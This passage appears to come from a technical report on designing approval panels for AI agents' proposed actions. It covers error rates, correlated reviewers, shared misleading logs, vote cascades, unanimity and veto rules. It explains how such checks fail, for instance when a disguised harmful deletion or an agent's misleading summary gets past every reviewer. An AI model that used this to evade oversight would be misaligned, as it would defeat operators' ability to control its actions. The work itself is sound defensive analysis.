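These rates are too high for the most dangerous actions. Banning the 10,000-to-1 deletions loses only 0.99C per proposal. If Yang's rates carried over, using the three Claude models would lose at least 4.6C, and using Opus with the pattern check at least 1.25C, even if they never refused a safe action. All five reviewers together might do better than a ban, but with only two misses in 560, their true rate of wrongful approval could still be slightly above 1%, which would make them worse than a ban.

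*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimous panels drawn from six older open models. The models reviewed 492 database queries that they had written themselves, and a panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Larger panels accepted fewer of both. Ullah and Serwadda recommend small unanimous panels of strong models, but even the best pairs and trios accepted up to about 60% of wrong queries. One model, CodeLlama 34B, could hardly tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones, which is another reason to keep an agent's own model off its panel.

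### What better vote counting can recover

If some judges repeat each other, a formula could give their votes less weight. Kohli tried two established methods, one that weights judges by accuracy and one that estimates their error rates from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A third method, which used the correlations between judges directly, closed about 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.

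Balasubramanian and colleagues had more success with six judges and a model of how pairs of judges vote together, allowing that pattern to differ between the two kinds of item. Compared with a simple majority vote, the method raised accuracy from 80% to 90% at judging whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 79% at recognising toxic comments, and from 60% to 68% at checking summaries. It learns from unlabelled votes, but it used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. The two results are compatible because Kohli did not test this method and measured progress against a much higher standard, the accuracy of an independent panel.

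Better vote counting can't help a veto rule distinguish between actions that every reviewer approves. If every reviewer approves both a safe deletion and a disguised harmful one, the votes are identical, so any formula that uses only the votes must reject all unanimously approved actions or none of them. Catching the harmful deletion takes new information, such as a check of what the volume contains.

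### Measuring joint failure with test actions

An operator can't tell from agreement alone how often the whole panel is wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines how much an operator can learn without knowing the right answers. Some shared errors are detectable because the models contradict themselves, accepting both a false claim and the true one that conflicts with it. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the contradiction check misses the error. To find those cases, the operator needs items whose answers are already known.

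To test an approval panel, the operator mixes harmful test actions into the normal queue, sends each one to the whole panel, and makes sure that none can take effect, whatever the vote. The share of test actions that gets enough votes to pass is the panel's rate of wrongful approval. This directly measures how often the reviewers fail together, without any assumption about how their errors are correlated.

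If a panel's true rate of wrongful approval is *a*, the chance that it stops all N harmful test actions is (1 − *a*)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence after a clean result, which is about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 clean tests, or about 3,000, as given earlier. If the panel approves one harmful action during testing, the number of tests needed rises to about 4,740, and if it approves two, to about 6,300.

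A perfect score on a small test therefore proves little. On one of Yang's three collections, the pattern check paired with any one model caught all 129 harmful actions, but that only shows that the two together miss fewer than about 2.3% of such actions. The developers had also used that collection to tune the rules. A test of 2,995 actions can fail a panel that is good enough, because a panel with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of finishing it without an error.

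Some decisions can tolerate a rate above 0.1%. In the 10,000-to-1 deletion example, a panel that refuses a quarter of safe deletions is better than a ban if it approves fewer than about 0.74% of harmful ones. About 400 tests on harmful deletions, with none approved, would be enough to show that. The operator also has to test safe actions to measure how many the panel refuses.

These bounds hold only if the tests resemble the harmful actions the agent will really propose. Yang's pattern check missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections its developers had worked with, but more than half in the unfamiliar one. A panel could stop 3,000 blatant commands to wipe a disk and still approve the deletion of a live database on a volume with "test" in its name. Better sources of tests include past incidents, near misses, harmful actions that the agent proposed in a sandbox, and attempts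 by skilled people to disguise a harmful request. Because nobody knows how common each type of harmful action will be, the operator should measure the miss rate for each type separately. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% for each of five types would take about 15,000 tests.

The tests also have to differ from one another. If someone generates 3,000 commands from 30 templates and the panel treats every copy of a template alike, the operator has effectively run only 30 tests. Even with a perfect score, the operator could then conclude only that the panel's error rate is below about 9.5%.

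Test materials can also hint at the right answer. In Yang's collections, 126 of the 560 harmful actions came with a human-written description containing a word that suggested the action was harmful. DeepSeek's model missed five of the 87 harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection when the descriptions were hidden, but none when it could see them. Tests should therefore show reviewers only what they would see in normal operation.

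A test result applies only to the models that were tested. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's harmful actions and wrongly stopped four of 379 safe ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions but wrongly stopped 76 safe ones. An update can therefore change both error rates, and a service can switch models without warning. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout one experiment, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. An operator should record which model cast each vote and repeat the tests whenever a model changes.

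## Reviewers who all see the same false picture

Reviewers with completely different training will still tend to reach the same wrong answer if they all read the same incorrect log. Replacing one AI model with a very different one makes shared habits of judgment less likely, but the reviewers still rely on the same information. To find out whether the log or the reviewers' judgment caused a joint failure, the operator can correct the log and ask the panel again. The log was at fault if the reviewers now refuse the action, and their judgment was at fault if they still approve it.

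### How one body of evidence limits a panel

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this can't be true of a real jury, whose members all hear the same testimony. For example, if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors won't reveal how it got there.

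In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. They imagine an ideal observer who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. The evidence is misleading if even this observer would reach the wrong verdict. Each juror agrees with the ideal observer more than half the time, and the jurors interpret the evidence independently.

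By Condorcet's theorem, as the jury grows, the majority then becomes almost certain to read the evidence as the ideal observer would, but its chance of being right only approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. The jurors' errors are therefore correlated. Someone who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit can infer that the evidence is misleading, and should expect the eleventh to acquit too.

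Suppose the three reviewers in the running example all use the same log, which is misleading for 5% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. Each reviewer also misreads the log one time in 18, which keeps the individual error rates at 10%. The table compares them with reviewers who each have a separate log that is equally unreliable but whose faults are independent of the others'.

| Panel | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
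|---|---|---|
| Separate logs, 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Separate logs, 2-of-2 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| One log, 3-of-3 | 4.2% | 20.0% |
| One log, 2-of-3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| One log, majority of a very large panel | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Two reviewers with separate logs approve fewer than a quarter as many harmful actions as three reviewers who share one log, and they refuse slightly fewer safe actions. An operator with this panel should pay for a second source of information before hiring a third reviewer.

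After three approvals based on one log, the odds that the action is safe are about 1,874 to 1, and no number of further approvals can raise them above 1,881 to 1. Dietrich and List prove the equivalent result for verdicts, that if the evidence is too weak, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. For the 10,000-to-1 deletions, no panel that relies on this log can do better than a ban. A vote could justify such a deletion only if the log were misleading for fewer than about 1% of actions.

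In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2002) point out that the limit holds even if some jurors miss part of the evidence, because everything they see comes from the same pool. Giving each reviewer a different page of the agent's log therefore doesn't remove the limit. But approval panels have one advantage over juries, because most legal systems forbid jurors to use evidence from outside the courtroom, while a reviewer can ask the cloud provider what a volume contains.

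### Three signatures on one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They took about $1.5 billion according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), or $1.46 billion according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The wallet had a k-of-n rule that required at least three signatures (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025) from six possible signers (Curvegrid, *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack*, 2025). The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives signed, according to a New York Times story reprinted as the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

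Bybit's three signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets. All three used a website run by Safe, which makes software for wallets that need several signatures. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website. It showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent them a different transaction to sign, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. Finance Magnates reports that investigators examined the browser files of all three signers and found the altered code.

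As a separate check, each signer approved the transaction on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the signing key and has its own screen. The screen could show the data actually being signed, but not in a form that people could easily read. Curvegrid notes that basic models of one popular device couldn't display the key details of such transactions at all. Zhou, who signed last, said he had not checked the data on his device, according to CertiK, a security firm. Even a signer who looked might have been fooled, because the false transaction resembled a genuine one from the month before, as Rivas and colleagues found. Bybit's automated risk engine didn't stop the theft either. A security researcher told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, and a transaction obtained by deception can look normal.

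The voting mechanism worked. All three signatures were genuine, so a program that verified them just before execution would have let the transaction through. A higher threshold would probably have added little. If each signer had a 5% chance of noticing the mismatch on the device, three signers would all miss it 86% of the time, and six would 74% of the time. If the device's display was unreadable, six signers would have been no more likely to notice the mismatch than one.

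A readable second display would have helped much more. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, the security firm Trail of Bits recommends that signers work out the expected transaction on a separate, secure computer and compare it with what the device shows. The firm had to infer some of Bybit's procedures from outside. It also suggests a delay before large transfers take effect. The attackers emptied the wallet within 13 Ethereum blocks, or less than three minutes, and Zhou learned of the theft about half an hour after he signed.

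### The agent's account and the AI's recommendation

A panel that reviews AI actions can easily end up in the position of Bybit's signers. The simplest design sends every reviewer the agent's own summary of what it plans to do and why. If the agent mistakes a live volume for a test copy, its summary will pass the mistake on to every reviewer, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive them.

At least one reviewer should therefore work from information that the agent did not write, such as the exact command and the provider's record of which databases use the volume. Two sources that look separate can amount to one, as when a dashboard and an inventory both take a volume's description from a label that the agent can edit.

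Operators may also give reviewers an AI-written recommendation to save time, which adds another shared source. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If three very experienced readers saw the same wrong suggestion and otherwise erred independently, all three would be wrong in about 16% of such cases. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so radiologists might rely on a real product more or less than they did in the study.

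Approval of an AI's advice can be very weak evidence that the advice is good. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants followed about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the wrong advice, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to accept correct advice as wrong advice. In the running example, an approval is nine times as likely if the action is safe than if it is unsafe. Even if three people like these participants judged the advice independently and all accepted it, the odds that it was correct would rise by a factor of only about 1.6. Richer interfaces did not help participants tell good advice from bad.

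Time pressure seems to make this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples gave an AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and gave it more weight under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Reviewers face the same obstacle if they have to open another system to check a recommendation.

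One way to reduce the problem is to ask reviewers about facts instead of asking whether they agree. For a deletion, a reviewer could answer "Has anything written to this volume in the past week?" before seeing any recommendation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 hard questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them more accurate when the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the AI's answers, didn't show this pattern, but they were 25 percentage points less accurate on the questions the AI got right.

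Another option is to collect the human and AI judgments separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They compared people who received AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judged separately and a second person broke any tie. This procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

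But when the AI was wrong, the separate procedure did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice. People who had reached the right answer themselves kept it 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, while a second person breaking the tie rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, presumably because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. This is a weakness of the 2-of-3 rule more than of separate judgments. For a dangerous action, the operator could collect the votes separately but treat any disagreement as a refusal, so that a tiebreaker can't overrule a correct objection.

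AI help before a vote may damage reviewers' independence less than AI help during it. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared groups of people diagnosing cancer. One group had AI assistance on the first 15 cases and none on the next 15. Its collective accuracy was 93.2%, compared with an expected 95.8% if its members' errors had been independent. A group that never had AI help reached 82.1%, compared with an expected 87.4% if errors had been independent. The assisted group was more accurate, and its members had fewer errors in common.

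Even a well-designed procedure can't guarantee independent judgments if the reviewers all consult the same chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. An operator may see three human votes that all repeat one AI's opinion.

### Copying earlier votes

Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's votes. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that copying can be rational. An informational cascade begins when someone who has seen earlier choices does best to follow them, regardless of her own information. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behaviour the same year.

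In the simplest version, two answers are equally likely to be right, and each person has a private clue that points to the right one with probability p. People choose in turn, see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them, and toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The first person follows her clue. If the second makes the same choice, the third has two choices to weigh against her one clue, so she copies them even if her clue points the other way. Her choice then tells the fourth person nothing new, and everyone after that copies too. In a long sequence, the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer is

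(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2 × (1 − p + p²))

When p is 0.9, this is 6%, however many people take part. If nine people with equally good clues voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only 0.09% of the time.

Cascades can make the last vote on an approval panel worthless. Suppose an operator requires three approvals for an action where a wrongful approval is 500 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The third reviewer sees two approvals, which put the odds that the action is safe at 8,019 to 1. If her own check suggests that it is harmful, the odds fall to 891 to 1, but she still approves because they are above the 500 to 1 threshold. The 3-of-3 rule now works like a 2-of-2 rule, and wrongful approvals rise from 0.1% to 1%. At Bybit, Zhou signed after two colleagues had, although it isn't known whether their signatures reassured him.

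Cascades arise when people see earlier verdicts without the evidence behind them. In a version of the model where people see all the earlier clues, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that enough contrary clues eventually change the group's choice. They also show that one new piece of public information can be enough to reverse a cascade, since a long run of identical choices may rest on the clues of only the first two people. Approval software should therefore hide the running count until everyone has voted, and the log should record which reviewers could see earlier approvals.

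### Sealed votes, then discussion

Hiding the votes prevents cascades, but it also stops reviewers from pooling what they know. In the PocketOS example, the automated check may be the only reviewer with a record that the volume holds a live database. Or only the engineer may know that the check's records are out of date. Discussion could correct the panel in either case.

A compromise is to collect sealed votes with short reasons, reveal them together, and then let the reviewers discuss and vote again. Committing to an answer first may make people harder to sway. In a small exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. This held after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence can also lead people to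 keep a wrong answer.

Whether the discussion helps depends on who changes their vote. Under a 3-of-3 rule with independent reviewers, exactly one reviewer refuses on 24.3% of safe actions and on 2.7% of harmful ones. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people changed their minds when an AI disagreed with them 34% of the time when they were wrong and 20% when they were right. If the lone dissenters change their votes at the same rates, wrongful refusals fall from 27.1% to 18.8%, but wrongful approvals rise from 0.1% to 0.64%. At these rates, discussion reduces the expected loss only if a wrongful approval is less than about 1,500 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. For the deletions, where it is 10,000 times as harmful, discussion more than doubles the expected loss, from 0.37C to 0.83C per proposal.

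Those rates come from people who saw an AI's contrary answer, and reviewers who exchange facts may do better. The operator can encourage this by letting dissenters switch to approval only when someone gives them a fact they can check at its source, such as the provider's own record of the volume. Being outnumbered would not be a reason to switch. Reviewers could change an approval to a refusal at any time and for any reason.

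The log should keep the sealed votes as well as the final ones. In Dietrich and List's 2002 model, everything jurors say to each other is part of their shared evidence, so a persuasive but false argument can mislead a whole panel, as a false log can. Three approvals after a discussion are weaker evidence than three sealed approvals, unless the discussion turned up something new that the reviewers then checked.

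## Vetoes and reviewers who vote with the rule in mind

So far, every reviewer has answered the same question, whether the action is safe. The case for unanimity is strongest when the operator instead gives each reviewer a different condition to check. Suppose a deletion is acceptable only if it is legal, opens no security hole and leaves a backup that can be used to restore the data. A lawyer, a security engineer and a backup specialist check one condition each. If the lawyer finds a court order to keep the data, her colleagues' approvals don't weaken her objection, because neither of them checked whether the deletion was legal.

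### Different conditions and repeated judgments

Suppose every harmful action in the running example breaks exactly one of the three conditions, and a third of harmful actions break each one. Each specialist misses 10% of the violations in her field and wrongly objects to 10% of the actions that meet her condition. The generalists in the table are the original reviewers, who each judge the whole action. All errors are independent.

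| Panel | Rule | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generalists | 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three generalists | 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three specialists | 2-of-3 | 82.8% | 2.8% |
| Three specialists | 3-of-3 | 8.1% | 27.1% |

A majority vote among specialists is almost useless, because the two who have nothing to object to outvote the one who does. Unanimity works far better, but specialists still approve 81 times as many harmful actions as generalists do under the same rule, since only one person checks each condition. The odds that an action is safe are 891 to 1 if all three specialists approve it, and about 32 to 1 if two approve and one refuses. Unanimity is therefore the best rule for these specialists when the harm from a wrongful approval, H, is between 32 and 891 times the loss from a wrongful refusal, C.

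For the deletions where H is 10,000 times C, the operator would need to assign several people to each condition. With three per condition and all nine required to approve, the expected loss is 0.66C per proposal, compared with 0.99C under a ban. However, the panel would block 61% of safe deletions.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, build this kind of unanimity into a design called AgentBound. It checks each action an agent proposes against three sources of authority: the permissions its owner delegated to it, the owner's signed rules of behaviour, and a contract describing what the action does on the target site. The strictest verdict applies, so no combination of approvals can override a single denial. In one example, an agent has permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount, but that permission can't show whether a particular refund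 needs a manager's consent, so a separate check has to cover it.

### What a decisive vote implies

When reviewers all answer the same question, a unanimity rule can give them a reason to vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed this for jurors who all want the right verdict. For an approval panel, approving corresponds to convicting, and a harmful action corresponds to an innocent defendant. In the simplest case, half of the actions are harmful, approving a harmful action is as bad as blocking a safe one, and the reviewers can't talk to each other. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

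Suppose one reviewer on a panel of six has evidence that suggests an action is harmful. Any refusal stops the action, so her vote matters only if the other five all approve, and she should vote as if she knew they had. If they vote on their own evidence, there are five favourable findings against her unfavourable one. The odds that the action is safe are then about 30 to 1, so she should approve. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen describes this as delegating the decision to the group, since its other members have information she lacks.

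But if all six reason this way, the panel approves everything, and the approvals she was relying on mean nothing. The model settles at an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only her own. Reviewers with favourable evidence always approve, and doubtful ones approve with some probability *g*. A reviewer then approves a safe action with probability 0.7 + 0.3*g* and a harmful one with probability 0.3 + 0.7*g*. For a doubtful reviewer to be willing to vote either way, the approvals of the other n − 1 must favour safety exactly as strongly as her own evidence favours harm:

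((0.7 + 0.3*g*) / (0.3 + 0.7*g*))ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 / 0.3

With three reviewers, the ratio inside the brackets must be the square root of 7/3, or about 1.53, which gives a *g* of 0.31. With six, it must be the fifth root of 7/3, or about 1.18, which gives a *g* of 0.65.

| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | Doubtful reviewers who approve | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval if all voted on their own evidence |
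|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14.1% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 65% | 18.6% | 48.5% | 0.07% |
| 9 | 77% | 20.0% | 48.0% | 0.002% |
| Very large panel | nearly 100% | 22.7% | 47.0% | 0% |

Wrongful approvals rise as the panel grows. The equation explains why: however many colleagues a reviewer has, their approvals together favour safety by a factor of only 7/3, the same as one approval from a reviewer who votes on her own evidence. Each added reviewer makes the others readier to approve, and this cancels the protection she brings. For evidence that is right with probability p, the rate of wrongful approval approaches

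((1 − p) / p) raised to the power p / (2p − 1)

By comparison, a simple majority of nine makes each type of error 9.9% of the time, and both error rates fall towards zero as the panel grows.

### Whether the rule fits the stakes

The result depends largely on requiring unanimity when both errors are equally bad, which is an odd combination. In the running example, a doubtful reviewer on a 3-of-3 panel who assumes that both colleagues approved puts the odds that the action is safe at 891 to 1. If H is 10,000 times C, those odds are far too low to justify approval, so she refuses, as her own evidence suggests. Reviewers have no reason to vote against their evidence when H is between 891 and 72,171 times C, the same range in which 3-of-3 was the best threshold.

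The problem appears when the rule is stricter than the stakes justify. If H is only 100 times C, doubtful reviewers on the 3-of-3 panel approve 23% of the time in equilibrium. The panel approves 2.9% of harmful actions and refuses 21% of safe ones, both higher rates than under a 2-of-3 vote.

Adding reviewers can create the same mismatch. If seven people must all approve a 10,000-to-1 deletion, a doubtful reviewer approves 22% of the time. The panel then wrongly approves about one in 5,000 harmful actions, up from one in ten million if doubtful reviewers always voted no, and it still blocks 43% of safe ones. An operator who adds signatures to a unanimity rule to be careful gives each signer more reason to ignore her doubts.

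### What people did in jury experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three and six people, each of whom had private evidence that was right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, people whose evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, compared with the theory's equilibrium rates of 31% and 65%. People did respond to the rule, and more strongly in larger groups, but the rate rose less with group size than the theory predicts.

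The verdicts contradicted the theory. Under unanimity, groups of six wrongly convicted in 3% of cases, compared with an equilibrium rate of 18.6%. Under majority rule, they wrongly convicted in 30% of cases. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the votes and the verdicts with a model called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, more often when the other option is only slightly worse, and they take each other's mistakes into account.

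Slips have lopsided effects under unanimity, because one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. If people with doubts vote to convict 48% of the time and nobody slips, a group of six wrongly convicts 6.6% of innocent defendants. If each person also votes to acquit by mistake one time in ten when she means to convict, that rate falls to 3.5%, close to what the experiment found. But the group would also acquit 81% of guilty defendants, compared with 64% without the slips. Adding a member who votes by coin toss to an approval panel has a similar effect, since the panel approves fewer harmful actions only because it approves fewer actions of any kind.

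### Treating a split vote as undecided

The original model also leaves out much of what happens in a real trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) defended the unanimity rule on these grounds. Coughlan's 1997 working paper adds mistrials and limited communication between jurors to the model, one at a time. For each addition, it identifies general conditions under which jurors do best to vote on their own evidence. When they do, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

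In most American criminal trials an acquittal must be unanimous too, and a jury that can't agree causes a mistrial, after which the prosecutor may try again. An approval panel could likewise treat a split vote as undecided and send the proposal to fresh reviewers. A doubtful reviewer's vote is then decisive if both colleagues' evidence favours approval or if both share her doubt. With three reviewers whose evidence is 70% accurate, the chances of these are 21% and 37%. In the second case, approving would undo a refusal that is probably right, so when she weighs both cases together, she does best to refuse.

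If every split vote goes to three new reviewers until a panel is unanimous, each error rate falls to 7.3%, compared with 21.6% for a single majority vote, but each proposal needs an average of 2.7 panels. The reviewers in the running example agree more often and would need only about 1.4 panels. Both of their error rates would fall to 0.14%, and the expected loss for the 10,000-to-1 deletions would fall from 0.37C to 0.14C.

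This differs from letting an agent resubmit a refused request until someone accepts it, because a unanimous refusal is final and approval still takes three votes. But it depends heavily on the new reviewers making different mistakes from the old ones. In the earlier example of disguised actions, which each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving, retrying raises wrongful approvals from 2.2% to 7.7% of all harmful actions. Panels that keep voting on a disguised action until they agree are more than three times as likely to approve it as to refuse it. After a split, the operator should therefore bring in a different source of information as well as new reviewers.

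Limited communication could mean a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one. If all the reviewers report their evidence honestly, they end up with the same information. If they also weigh the two errors alike, they will then vote the same way, so the threshold hardly matters.

Reviewers are less likely to report honestly if they weigh the errors differently. An engineer under pressure to finish the deletion might vote to approve it in the straw poll despite her doubts, because her vote could win over a more cautious colleague. Asking each reviewer to state a checkable fact along with her vote makes such misreporting harder.

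### Separating a refusal from a veto

Under plain unanimity, a reviewer with a slight doubt can either approve anyway or block the action. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested a rule that lets each voter approve, refuse or veto. The proposal passes if a majority approves and nobody vetoes, so a single refusal counts against it without blocking it.

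In the experiment, 864 people at the University of Bonn voted in groups of nine. The computer picked a blue or a red jar at random and showed each person one ball from it. Everyone in a group earned more if the group chose the right jar. Choosing red meant keeping things as they were, so it corresponds to refusing an action. In one version, each ball matched the color of its jar 70% of the time. In the other, the blue jar held 99% blue balls and the red jar held 30% red ones, so a single red ball was stronger evidence than eight blue ones. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the second half of the experiment.

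| Rule | Red ball is weak evidence | One red ball should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| Unanimity needed for blue | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Same veto rule, relabelled | 36.3% | 15.7% |

Majority and unanimity each did badly in one version. The veto rule did about as well as the better of the two in both versions, since the difference between it and unanimity in the second was not statistically significant. Most people used the veto sensibly. Those who saw a red ball vetoed 2% of the time when the ball was weak evidence and 84% of the time when it was strong evidence.

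People behaved much less uniformly under plain unanimity. With weak evidence, 31% of people always blocked when they saw a red ball and 41% never did. When there were more red balls than blue, groups almost never chose wrongly, so nearly all of the extra mistakes under unanimity were wrongful refusals.

The last row of the table shows how much the wording matters. Bouton and colleagues kept the same three options but labelled the veto "red" and the ordinary refusal "abstain". People who saw a red ball vetoed 28% of the time instead of 2%, apparently because "red" looked like the natural answer, and the benefit of the veto rule disappeared. Software with a large "Reject" button that blocks the action and a small "Abstain" link for mild doubts would encourage the same mistake. A "Refuse" button should record an ordinary vote against the action, and a separate "Veto" button should block it.

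In theory, too, the veto rule should do at least as well as the others when everyone has the same goal. It works like majority rule if nobody uses the veto and like unanimity if nobody uses the ordinary refusal, so the best way of voting under either rule is also available here. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, showed that majority rules with a veto are better for everyone than the usual unanimous rules in a broad class of situations. A veto rule doesn't guarantee good results, because a group can also settle into voting as it would under plain unanimity, with doubtful members sometimes approving and sometimes vetoing. If nobody else casts an ordinary refusal, a single ordinary refusal can't change the result, so no member gains by casting one.

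In the running example, a veto can replace unanimity unless the stakes are very high. Suppose each reviewer finds conclusive evidence of danger, such as a record of a live database, on 50% of harmful actions and no safe ones. She has mild doubts about another 40% of harmful actions and 10% of safe ones, and approves the rest. If conclusive evidence triggers a veto and mild doubts count as ordinary refusals, a 2-of-3 rule with vetoes approves 1.3% of harmful actions instead of 2.8%, and still refuses only 2.8% of safe ones. This rule is better than a plain 2-of-3 vote at any stakes, and better than unanimity until H reaches about 2,000 times C. Well above that ratio, as with the 10,000-to-1 deletions, even one reviewer's mild doubt should block the action.

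### Quorums, vetoes and escalation in agent designs

Agent products mostly ask one person for approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets that person approve, edit or reject each call to an outside tool. Editing is useful because someone unsure about a deletion can add a backup step instead of blocking it.

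*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a fuller voting rule. The system rejects an action if anyone with veto power refuses it or if total refusals reach a set limit. Otherwise, it approves the action if there are enough approvals and escalates it if there are not. The prototype has seven reviewers of five types, including written-policy checks, checks of what depends on the resource, and a link to a human. A high-risk action needs four approvals from at least three types of reviewer. If the action affects a protected resource, the two dependency checks and the human link can each veto it.

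If all seven reviewers had the running example's error rates and erred independently, requiring four approvals from three types would lead to wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals about 0.3% of the time each. Adding the three vetoes would reduce wrongful approvals to about 0.03% but raise wrongful refusals to 27%, the same as under a 3-of-3 rule. (These figures ignore the separate limit on refusals, which depends on the operator's settings.) A veto should therefore go to a reviewer who rarely blocks safe actions, or who checks a condition that nobody else on the panel covers.

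All seven reviewers also read the same file, which one component compiles from inventories and other records. He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised this component, but an out-of-date record could still mislead all seven, as a shared log would.

Escalation can have the same weakness. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds. In its example, a human approver receives a summary of the agent's plan. If the summary leaves out the live database, a senior manager is no more likely to notice the omission than the reviewers were.

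A fixed rule can veto an action without a vote. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies fixed rules for denying actions, then fixed rules for allowing them, and sends the remaining actions to a human. Because the denial rules come first, no later approval can override them. A fixed rule also produces the same result whether it is the only check or one of seven, unlike a reviewer who might withhold a veto because of what the others may know.

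These are designs, and they provide little evidence about how well such panels judge. He and Yu tested theirs on 10,000 synthetic requests, 2,400 of them unsafe or adversarial. Many of the unsafe ones had faults such as stale records or malformed votes, which the design already treats as reasons to refuse or escalate. He and Yu interpret a perfect score as showing that the software enforced its own rules in a controlled setting. The kind of testing described earlier for AI panels is still needed to find out whether the reviewers would recognise a dangerous action that looks routine.

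### Whether language models vote this way

No published experiment seems to put language models in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's situation. The nearest work concerns elections. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives a model a set of preferences and a voting rule, then calculates the result of every ballot the model could cast. This separates models that vote sincerely, even when misreporting their preferences would get them a better result, from those that try to manipulate the result and miscalculate. But the voters in these elections want different outcomes. Members of an approval panel can all want the same outcome and still vote against their own evidence, so a model that votes sincerely in an election might not do so on a panel.

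*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that language-model agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise. A strategic reviewer differs from these agents because she yields to a majority she only imagines. If the finding extends to approval panels, a model could approve an action despite a doubt, and the operator might still learn of that doubt by asking for the model's findings separately.

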